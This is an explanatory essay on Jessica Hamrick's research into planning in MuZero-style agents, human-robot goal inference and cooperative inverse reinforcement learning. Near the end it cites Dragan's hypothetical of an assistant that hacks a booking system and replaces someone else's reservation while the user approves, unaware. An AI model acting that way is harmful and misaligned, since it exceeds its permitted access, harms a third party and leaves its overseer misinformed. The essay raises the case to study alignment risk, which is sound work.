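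Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised scores by a median of only about two points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the agent information it could not normally see, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

A perfect simulator can't correct errors in the agent's estimates of value. The researchers showed this by replacing MuZero's search with one that tried every action in turn, ignoring the policy. Scores collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. The network had learned accurate values for the actions the agent usually took, but its estimates for many rarely tried actions seem to have been wrong. The exhaustive search evaluated these actions too, and sometimes chose one whose estimated value was much too high.

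The team then trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in the simplified Pacman and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, extra search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then scores fell sharply. The perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores still leveled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new kind of maze.

In the abstract for the 2023 talk at the University of Bristol, Hamrick wrote that planning is "incredibly useful" during training but helps with decisions in the moment only in certain circumstances, contrary to the researchers' intuitions. But in the 2020 paper, Hamrick and colleagues had predicted that learning would be one of the main benefits of search. They had also predicted that planning with a good model would help agents handle new situations, but it helped much less than the usual arguments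 for planning suggest.

### New levels and new tasks

The maze results left open what would help an agent generalize. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on new levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Q-learning agent scored 0.36. Teaching it to predict rewards and values several steps ahead, without using those predictions to plan, raised the score to 0.45. MuZero, which also plans, scored 0.50. About two-thirds of MuZero's advantage over the Q-learning agent therefore came with learning a model, without planning.

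The largest improvement came from self-supervision, training the model to predict more about the world than its rewards. When MuZero also learned to predict its own future hidden states, its score rose to 0.64. Images of what the agents had encoded suggested that self-supervision helped them keep track of details such as the positions of characters and enemies. Self-supervision made little difference when the agents trained on only ten levels, but it made a large difference when they trained on 100 or more.

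These gains did not carry over to new tasks. Anand and colleagues also trained agents to do ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, then gave them different tasks without further training. MuZero succeeded 97.6% of the time on the original tasks but only 26.5% on the new ones. That was still much better than the Q-learning agent's 6.8%, but self-supervision did not improve MuZero's success rate on the new tasks. They suggest that the model had too little data from outside its training tasks, and that an agent has to discover what a new task rewards even if it already knows how the arm moves.

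In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) tried to fix the lack of varied experience by letting agents explore before giving them any task. A fixed network with random weights turned each observation into numbers, which the agent tried to predict. The agent's curiosity reward was its prediction error, so it sought out unfamiliar situations, where its predictions were poor.

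In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the researchers compared agents that did or did not use a world model in each stage. Agents score higher when they more often complete a wide range of the game's 22 achievements.

| While exploring | While learning the task | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | World model | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| World model | No world model | 8.8 | 5.0 |
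| No world model | World model | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| No world model | No world model | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| No exploration | World model | 4.4 | 8.5 |

Using a world model in both stages was clearly best, though the ranking of the other agents depends on the measure. Human experts scored 50.5, so even the best agent was far from mastering the game. When Walker and colleagues carried over only some of the agent's parts from exploration, they found that both the world model and the policy mattered. That fits the MuZero results, in which search worked poorly without a good policy to guide it.

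The benefits were smaller in other settings. On a simulated desk with the same objects throughout, exploring first helped the agent learn faster but did not improve its final performance. When a robot arm had to handle new objects, the agent was slightly ahead of one trained from scratch, but only early in training. Agents that had explored without a world model did worse than agents trained from scratch. Walker and colleagues suspect that knowing how the arm moves was not enough when the objects had changed.

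### How these agents compare with people

In her review *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning* (2019), Hamrick distinguishes background planning, which uses a world model to train a policy, from decision-time planning, which uses it to choose the next action. People seem to do both. Someone who practices a throw in their head and later throws better has learned by thinking, much as MuZero's network learns from search. Someone who imagines a stack of dishes before adding a plate is planning at decision time. The MuZero experiments measure how much each kind of planning helps one kind of agent, and the balance may be different for people.

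The review also describes where agents fell short of people, who can get a lot from a few incomplete and possibly very inaccurate simulations. Most planning programs needed many simulations and a mostly accurate model. The human experiments support the claim about people, since the results fit best with people running only a handful of simulations. SAVE later reduced the number of simulations an agent needs, but it used a perfect model. MuZero's trouble with long searches suggests that agents still had difficulty planning with an inaccurate one.

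Hamrick also pointed out that people apply the same knowledge to many tasks, while researchers usually trained a separate model for each task or small group of tasks. The later robot-arm experiments confirmed that this was a serious limitation. People can even reason about impossible worlds, such as one in which blueberries replace the Earth, and Hamrick's review left open the question of how an agent could do the same.

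### What may carry over to current systems

These results are all now dated, and they come from games and simulated control. They may not carry over to language models, which learn from a wide range of text and deal with many kinds of question.

Learning a good world model is still "often challenging" in robotics, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), especially for systems with many moving parts or random behavior. One approach it describes is to estimate a range of plausible models instead of a single one, and to account for that range when planning. This could make a planner more cautious where its model is unreliable, though it would not correct the errors in estimated value that misled MuZero's exhaustive search.

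Reasoning language models such as Gemini 2.5 write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their developers face much the same problem as the spaceship agent's manager, because every extra step takes time and computing power, and easy questions need fewer steps. But these steps are not necessarily simulations, since a model may use them to recall a fact, do arithmetic or check an earlier answer. Turning them off would therefore measure the combined value of all these uses, whereas the MuZero experiments could isolate the value of search.

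The small benefit of extra search in MuZero is also weak evidence about how long a language model should think. Most of the MuZero tests used tasks that the agent had already practiced extensively, so it had little left to gain from planning. A language model often faces questions unlike any it has practiced, where more thinking may help more. Researchers could test this fairly by adapting the spaceship study's method. They could penalize each step of reasoning, then compare a model that decides for itself when to stop with one that always uses the best fixed number of steps.

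In *LMBuild* (2026), language-model agents design structures from written instructions, choose the joints and materials, and specify the order of assembly. The benchmark compares agents that have one, two or three rounds to improve a design using feedback. More rounds give an agent more chances to correct its mistakes, so a better final design could come from the feedback rather than from foresight. To measure planning, researchers would also need to test how well the agent predicts a structure's faults before it receives any feedback.

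## A formal model of value alignment, tested on simulated people

The agents in the previous section all received their reward from the environment. By contrast, a robot helping in someone's kitchen has to work out what that person wants, usually by watching them. Hamrick worked on this problem during their PhD at Berkeley, beginning with two studies of people and robots working together. Both were first presented in 2016, and Chang Liu, Jaime Fisac and Hamrick contributed equally to them.

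### Guessing what a partner will do next

In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2016), Liu, Hamrick and colleagues asked people to work with a virtual robot to clear five or six targets on a screen as quickly as possible. Either partner could clear some targets alone, but others needed both at once. People clicked on the target they wanted next, and their avatar traveled to it.

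Each participant worked with three robots. A "fixed" robot planned once and changed its plan only if the plan became unworkable. A "reactive" robot replanned each time the person reached a target, and a "predictive" robot replanned while the person was still on the way. For half the participants, the predictive robot knew the chosen target immediately. For the rest, it inferred the target from the avatar's path, using Bayes' rule and the assumption that people tend to move toward their goal. The avatar's path curved so that this robot would make mistakes, and the robot guessed wrong about 27% of the time.

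Among the 196 participants in the analysis, teams with the reactive robot finished 0.52 seconds sooner on average than teams with the fixed one. The robot that inferred the target saved another 0.47 seconds, and the one that knew the target saved another 0.69. People also rated the inferring robot 0.91 points above the reactive one on a seven-point scale. Acting on a guess that could be wrong was better than waiting, probably because the robot kept revising its plan. But people could not steer their avatars, so the study doesn't show how well the method would interpret natural movement.

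Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, asked how a robot could make its own plan easy to guess. The shortest route through five targets may start with a move that leaves several sensible ways to continue, so a slightly longer route can be easier to guess if only one order makes sense after its first move. Their planner picks the route that gives an observer who has seen the first t moves the best chance of guessing the rest. It assumes that observers expect shorter routes, with each route's probability proportional to e^(−β × length).

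In an online experiment, 200 people saw zero, one or two moves and predicted the others. The model's estimates of how often people would guess correctly correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.87. A robot that planned for an observer who had seen two moves often looked absurd to people who had seen fewer, one of whom wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall."

Fourteen other people then used a phone to steer a toy robot, which had to disable sensors before a larger robot reached them. They succeeded more often when the larger robot planned to be predictable after one move than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred the predictable robot. These results support the assumption that people expect others to act roughly, but not perfectly, efficiently. But in both studies, the robot already knew what the team was trying to achieve.

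### A game in which only the human knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formal definition of value alignment for cases where the robot does not know the goal. In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and the goal θ. Only the human knows the goal, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible one. Both players see the situation and each other's actions, and the rules of the game give the probability of each next situation.

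Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if no robot were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way is not always the best way to teach a robot, even if the robot expects it. In one of their examples, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would then infer that paperclips are much more valuable and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

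Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that a single planner can find the best pair of strategies by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which some relevant facts are hidden. The robot then needs to consider only the current situation and its belief, the probability it gives each goal. This solution assumes that both players are rational and can agree on their strategies beforehand, which is unrealistic for people.

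### The pragmatic robot

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational human with a simulated person who makes mistakes. Hamrick was one of the paper's ten authors. In each turn the robot acts first. The person sees its action and then chooses their own with this probability:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp[β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)]

Here b is the robot's belief, and Q is the total reward the team can expect if the goal is θ. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best action.

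Q depends on what the robot will do after it has learned from the person's action. An action can therefore have a high Q because it informs the robot, even if it doesn't help make the meal. This makes the simulated person pedagogic. Fisac and colleagues adapted the idea from a 2014 model of human teaching in which the teacher aims to change the learner's beliefs. In their model, the person just wants the task to succeed, and teaches when that helps.

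The robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) b(θ)

In an illustration with fixed values, the robot gives soup a probability of 0.2 and salad 0.8. Only the salad contains spinach. The person can add spinach or wait, and they wait.

Suppose that for someone who wants soup, waiting has a Q of 1 and adding spinach has a Q of 0. With β = 2.5, the probability of waiting is e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + 1), or about 0.924. A literal robot assumes that someone who wants salad would act as if the robot already knew this. The robot could add the spinach itself, so the person would have no reason to prefer either action, and the probability of waiting is 0.5. The robot's new probability for soup is:

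(0.2 × 0.924) / (0.2 × 0.924 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person knows it is unsure. Someone who wanted salad would then have a good reason to add the spinach, so the robot gives waiting a probability of only 0.076 under salad:

(0.2 × 0.924) / (0.2 × 0.924 + 0.8 × 0.076) ≈ 0.75

The same wait leaves the literal robot expecting salad but persuades the pragmatic robot that soup is more likely. The robot then chooses the action with the highest expected Q, averaged over the possible goals and the person's likely responses:

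a_R = argmax Σ_θ Σ_a_H b(θ) P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)

The illustration took the Q-values as given, but the robot has to calculate them:

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ E[ Q(s′, b′, a′_H, a′_R; θ) ]

E means the average over what may happen next, and γ weights later rewards, as in Q-learning. The calculation is circular because the value of waiting depends on b′, what the robot will believe afterward. That belief depends on how likely the person was to wait, which depends on the value of waiting. The program therefore has to find values and beliefs that are consistent with each other, working backward one step at a time from the end of the task.

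### The kitchen test

Fisac and colleagues tested the method in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Both partners can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. The team succeeds only if it makes the meal the human has in mind. With four possible recipes, all equally likely at the start, the success rates were:

| Simulated person | Standard IRL | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
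|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (many mistakes) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 (few mistakes) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

No people took part, and the simulated person behaved exactly as the robot assumed. The comparison also changes two things at once, because in the standard IRL condition the person does not teach and the robot does not expect teaching.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. Hamrick was not an author of this paper, but five of its six authors had worked on the 2017 one. In a similar cooking task with four recipes, they paired each kind of simulated person with robots that made different assumptions:

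| Simulated person | Pragmatic robot, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic robot, expects mistakes | Literal robot, expects no mistakes | Literal robot, expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, some mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, some mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

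Most of the benefit came from the person's teaching. When the person taught, a literal robot that expected no mistakes did as well as the pragmatic robots. The pragmatic robots outperformed only the literal robot that expected mistakes, perhaps because that robot could dismiss a deliberate signal as an error.

### Conventions and computing time

In their 2017 paper, Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a game can have several self-consistent solutions. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for the blue object seems natural, but pressing blue to ask for the red one would work just as well if both partners expected it. A robot that had settled on the wrong convention would misread every request. People often converge on the more obvious convention, and the researchers say that robots will probably need to do the same.

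They also concede that their method remains too slow for large problems. Malik and colleagues reduced the computation considerably. The original CIRL solution requires checking every rule that assigns the human one action for each possible goal. With four recipes as the possible goals and four actions for each player, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules, and combining them with the robot's four actions gives 1,024 options at every step. Because the planner works backward, it has already computed the robot's later responses. It can use these to calculate what the human would do for each goal, which leaves only the robot's four actions to compare.

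With two ingredients and three recipes, the new method cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second. The new method also works with other models of human error, as long as the person's choices depend on Q.

### When people don't teach as expected

The pragmatic robot draws strong conclusions from what a person does not do. In the soup example, someone who wanted salad might have waited because they were looking for a knife. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to treat a teacher as someone who is just doing the task, or to treat someone who is just doing the task as a teacher. Dragan was also an author of the 2017 paper.

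Let U(person, robot) be how well a pair does. Milli and Dragan proved that:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

A literal person is one who ignores what the robot might learn. The proof takes three steps:

- The pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result.
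- The pedagogic person adapts their behavior to help a literal robot, so they do at least as well with it as a literal person would.
- The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't improve the result.

A robot that wrongly assumes people are literal therefore does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes they are teaching. This holds for any task in which the robot and the person want the same outcome, provided that the robot responds optimally to its model of the person and that teaching helps a literal robot.

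Real people may not meet those conditions, so Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 participants each had to cross a grid to a goal. The grid had tiles of three colors, and each color was either safe or lost them two points. Some participants simply did the task. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's points. The robots had to infer from the routes which colors were safe.

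As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one when people were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot had been better with simulated teachers, so the problem was that real teachers did not behave like the simulated ones.

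One reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model better described only 70% of the participants who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's, so something else about the way people taught must also have lowered its accuracy.

Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers' actions more accurately did not help. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better at predicting actions but worse at inferring goals. In a kitchen version of their example, a person makes soup three times and salad six times, and waits during one of the soups and two of the salads. An accurate model gives waiting a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so a robot that starts out thinking soup and salad equally likely learns nothing from a wait. If the model wrongly raises that probability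 to 2/3 for salad alone, a wait leads the robot to assign salad a probability of 2/3, which is correct. The less accurate model gives the better inference because its error cancels the robot's mistaken starting belief. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

The grid experiment seriously challenges the 2017 paper's central assumption, but it tested a different situation. The participants were teaching another person and could not see what the robots had inferred. In ChefWorld, the person and robot take turns, so the person could notice and correct a misunderstanding.

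Malik and colleagues had tried live collaboration in a small pilot study, in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot on a screen. The pragmatic robot was clearly more successful only when there were five possible recipes, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot. However, the researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, ten of them had a technical background, and each task lasted only two steps. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This is encouraging evidence that some people teach without being prompted, but it is not conclusive.

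### Larger games and language models

Researchers now often call CIRL and related problems assistance games. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues applied the idea on a much larger scale with AssistanceZero, which helps people build structures in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they have in mind. AssistanceZero combines tree search, as in AlphaZero, with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the reward. In a study with real people, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This shows that an assistance game can be useful well beyond a toy kitchen, though we can't tell from the reduction in actions whether people were deliberately teaching the assistant.

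In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk given while working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) recalled once worrying that a robot told to clean a room would not know to leave a house of cards standing. Current language models know such things, but Dragan is now concerned that developers can't reliably turn that knowledge into the goal a model pursues, and instead train it on human feedback that may be wrong. For example, a person might approve of an assistant that got them a restaurant table, unaware that it had hacked the booking system and replaced someone else's reservation.

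Dragan recommends that a system stay uncertain about what people want, as the robot in a CIRL game does, instead of settling on a single best guess. But Dragan adds that this can't correct feedback that is wrong in a consistent way. The same caution applies to reading meaning into what a user leaves out. If someone asks a model to fix one function and doesn't mention the tests, a pragmatic reading is that they want the tests left alone, but they may have forgotten them.

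### Hamrick's views on AI safety

Little is on record about Hamrick's own views on AI safety. The most direct statement Hamrick has signed is in the 2017 paper, which calls the short-term and long-term challenges of alignment "inherently coupled". It predicts that making robots better at understanding and coordinating with their users will help solve the general problem of aligning AI, and says that whether advanced AI benefits society will depend on its ability to learn human values correctly. The paper won a Blue Sky Award from the Computing Community Consortium, and its funders included Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Because Hamrick is one of ten authors, the paper doesn't show how much weight Hamrick personally gives these claims, or how large Hamrick thinks the risks are.

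The paper is the only publication on Hamrick's 2019 CV with value alignment in its title. The published notes for Hamrick's interviews on TalkRL and Brain Inspired (*BI 051 Jess Hamrick*, 2019) list topics such as mental simulation, planning and construction, but not safety. The notes are short summaries, so safety may still have come up. Hamrick's more recent note for Data Skeptic describes their work on reasoning and reinforcement learning without mentioning safety or alignment.
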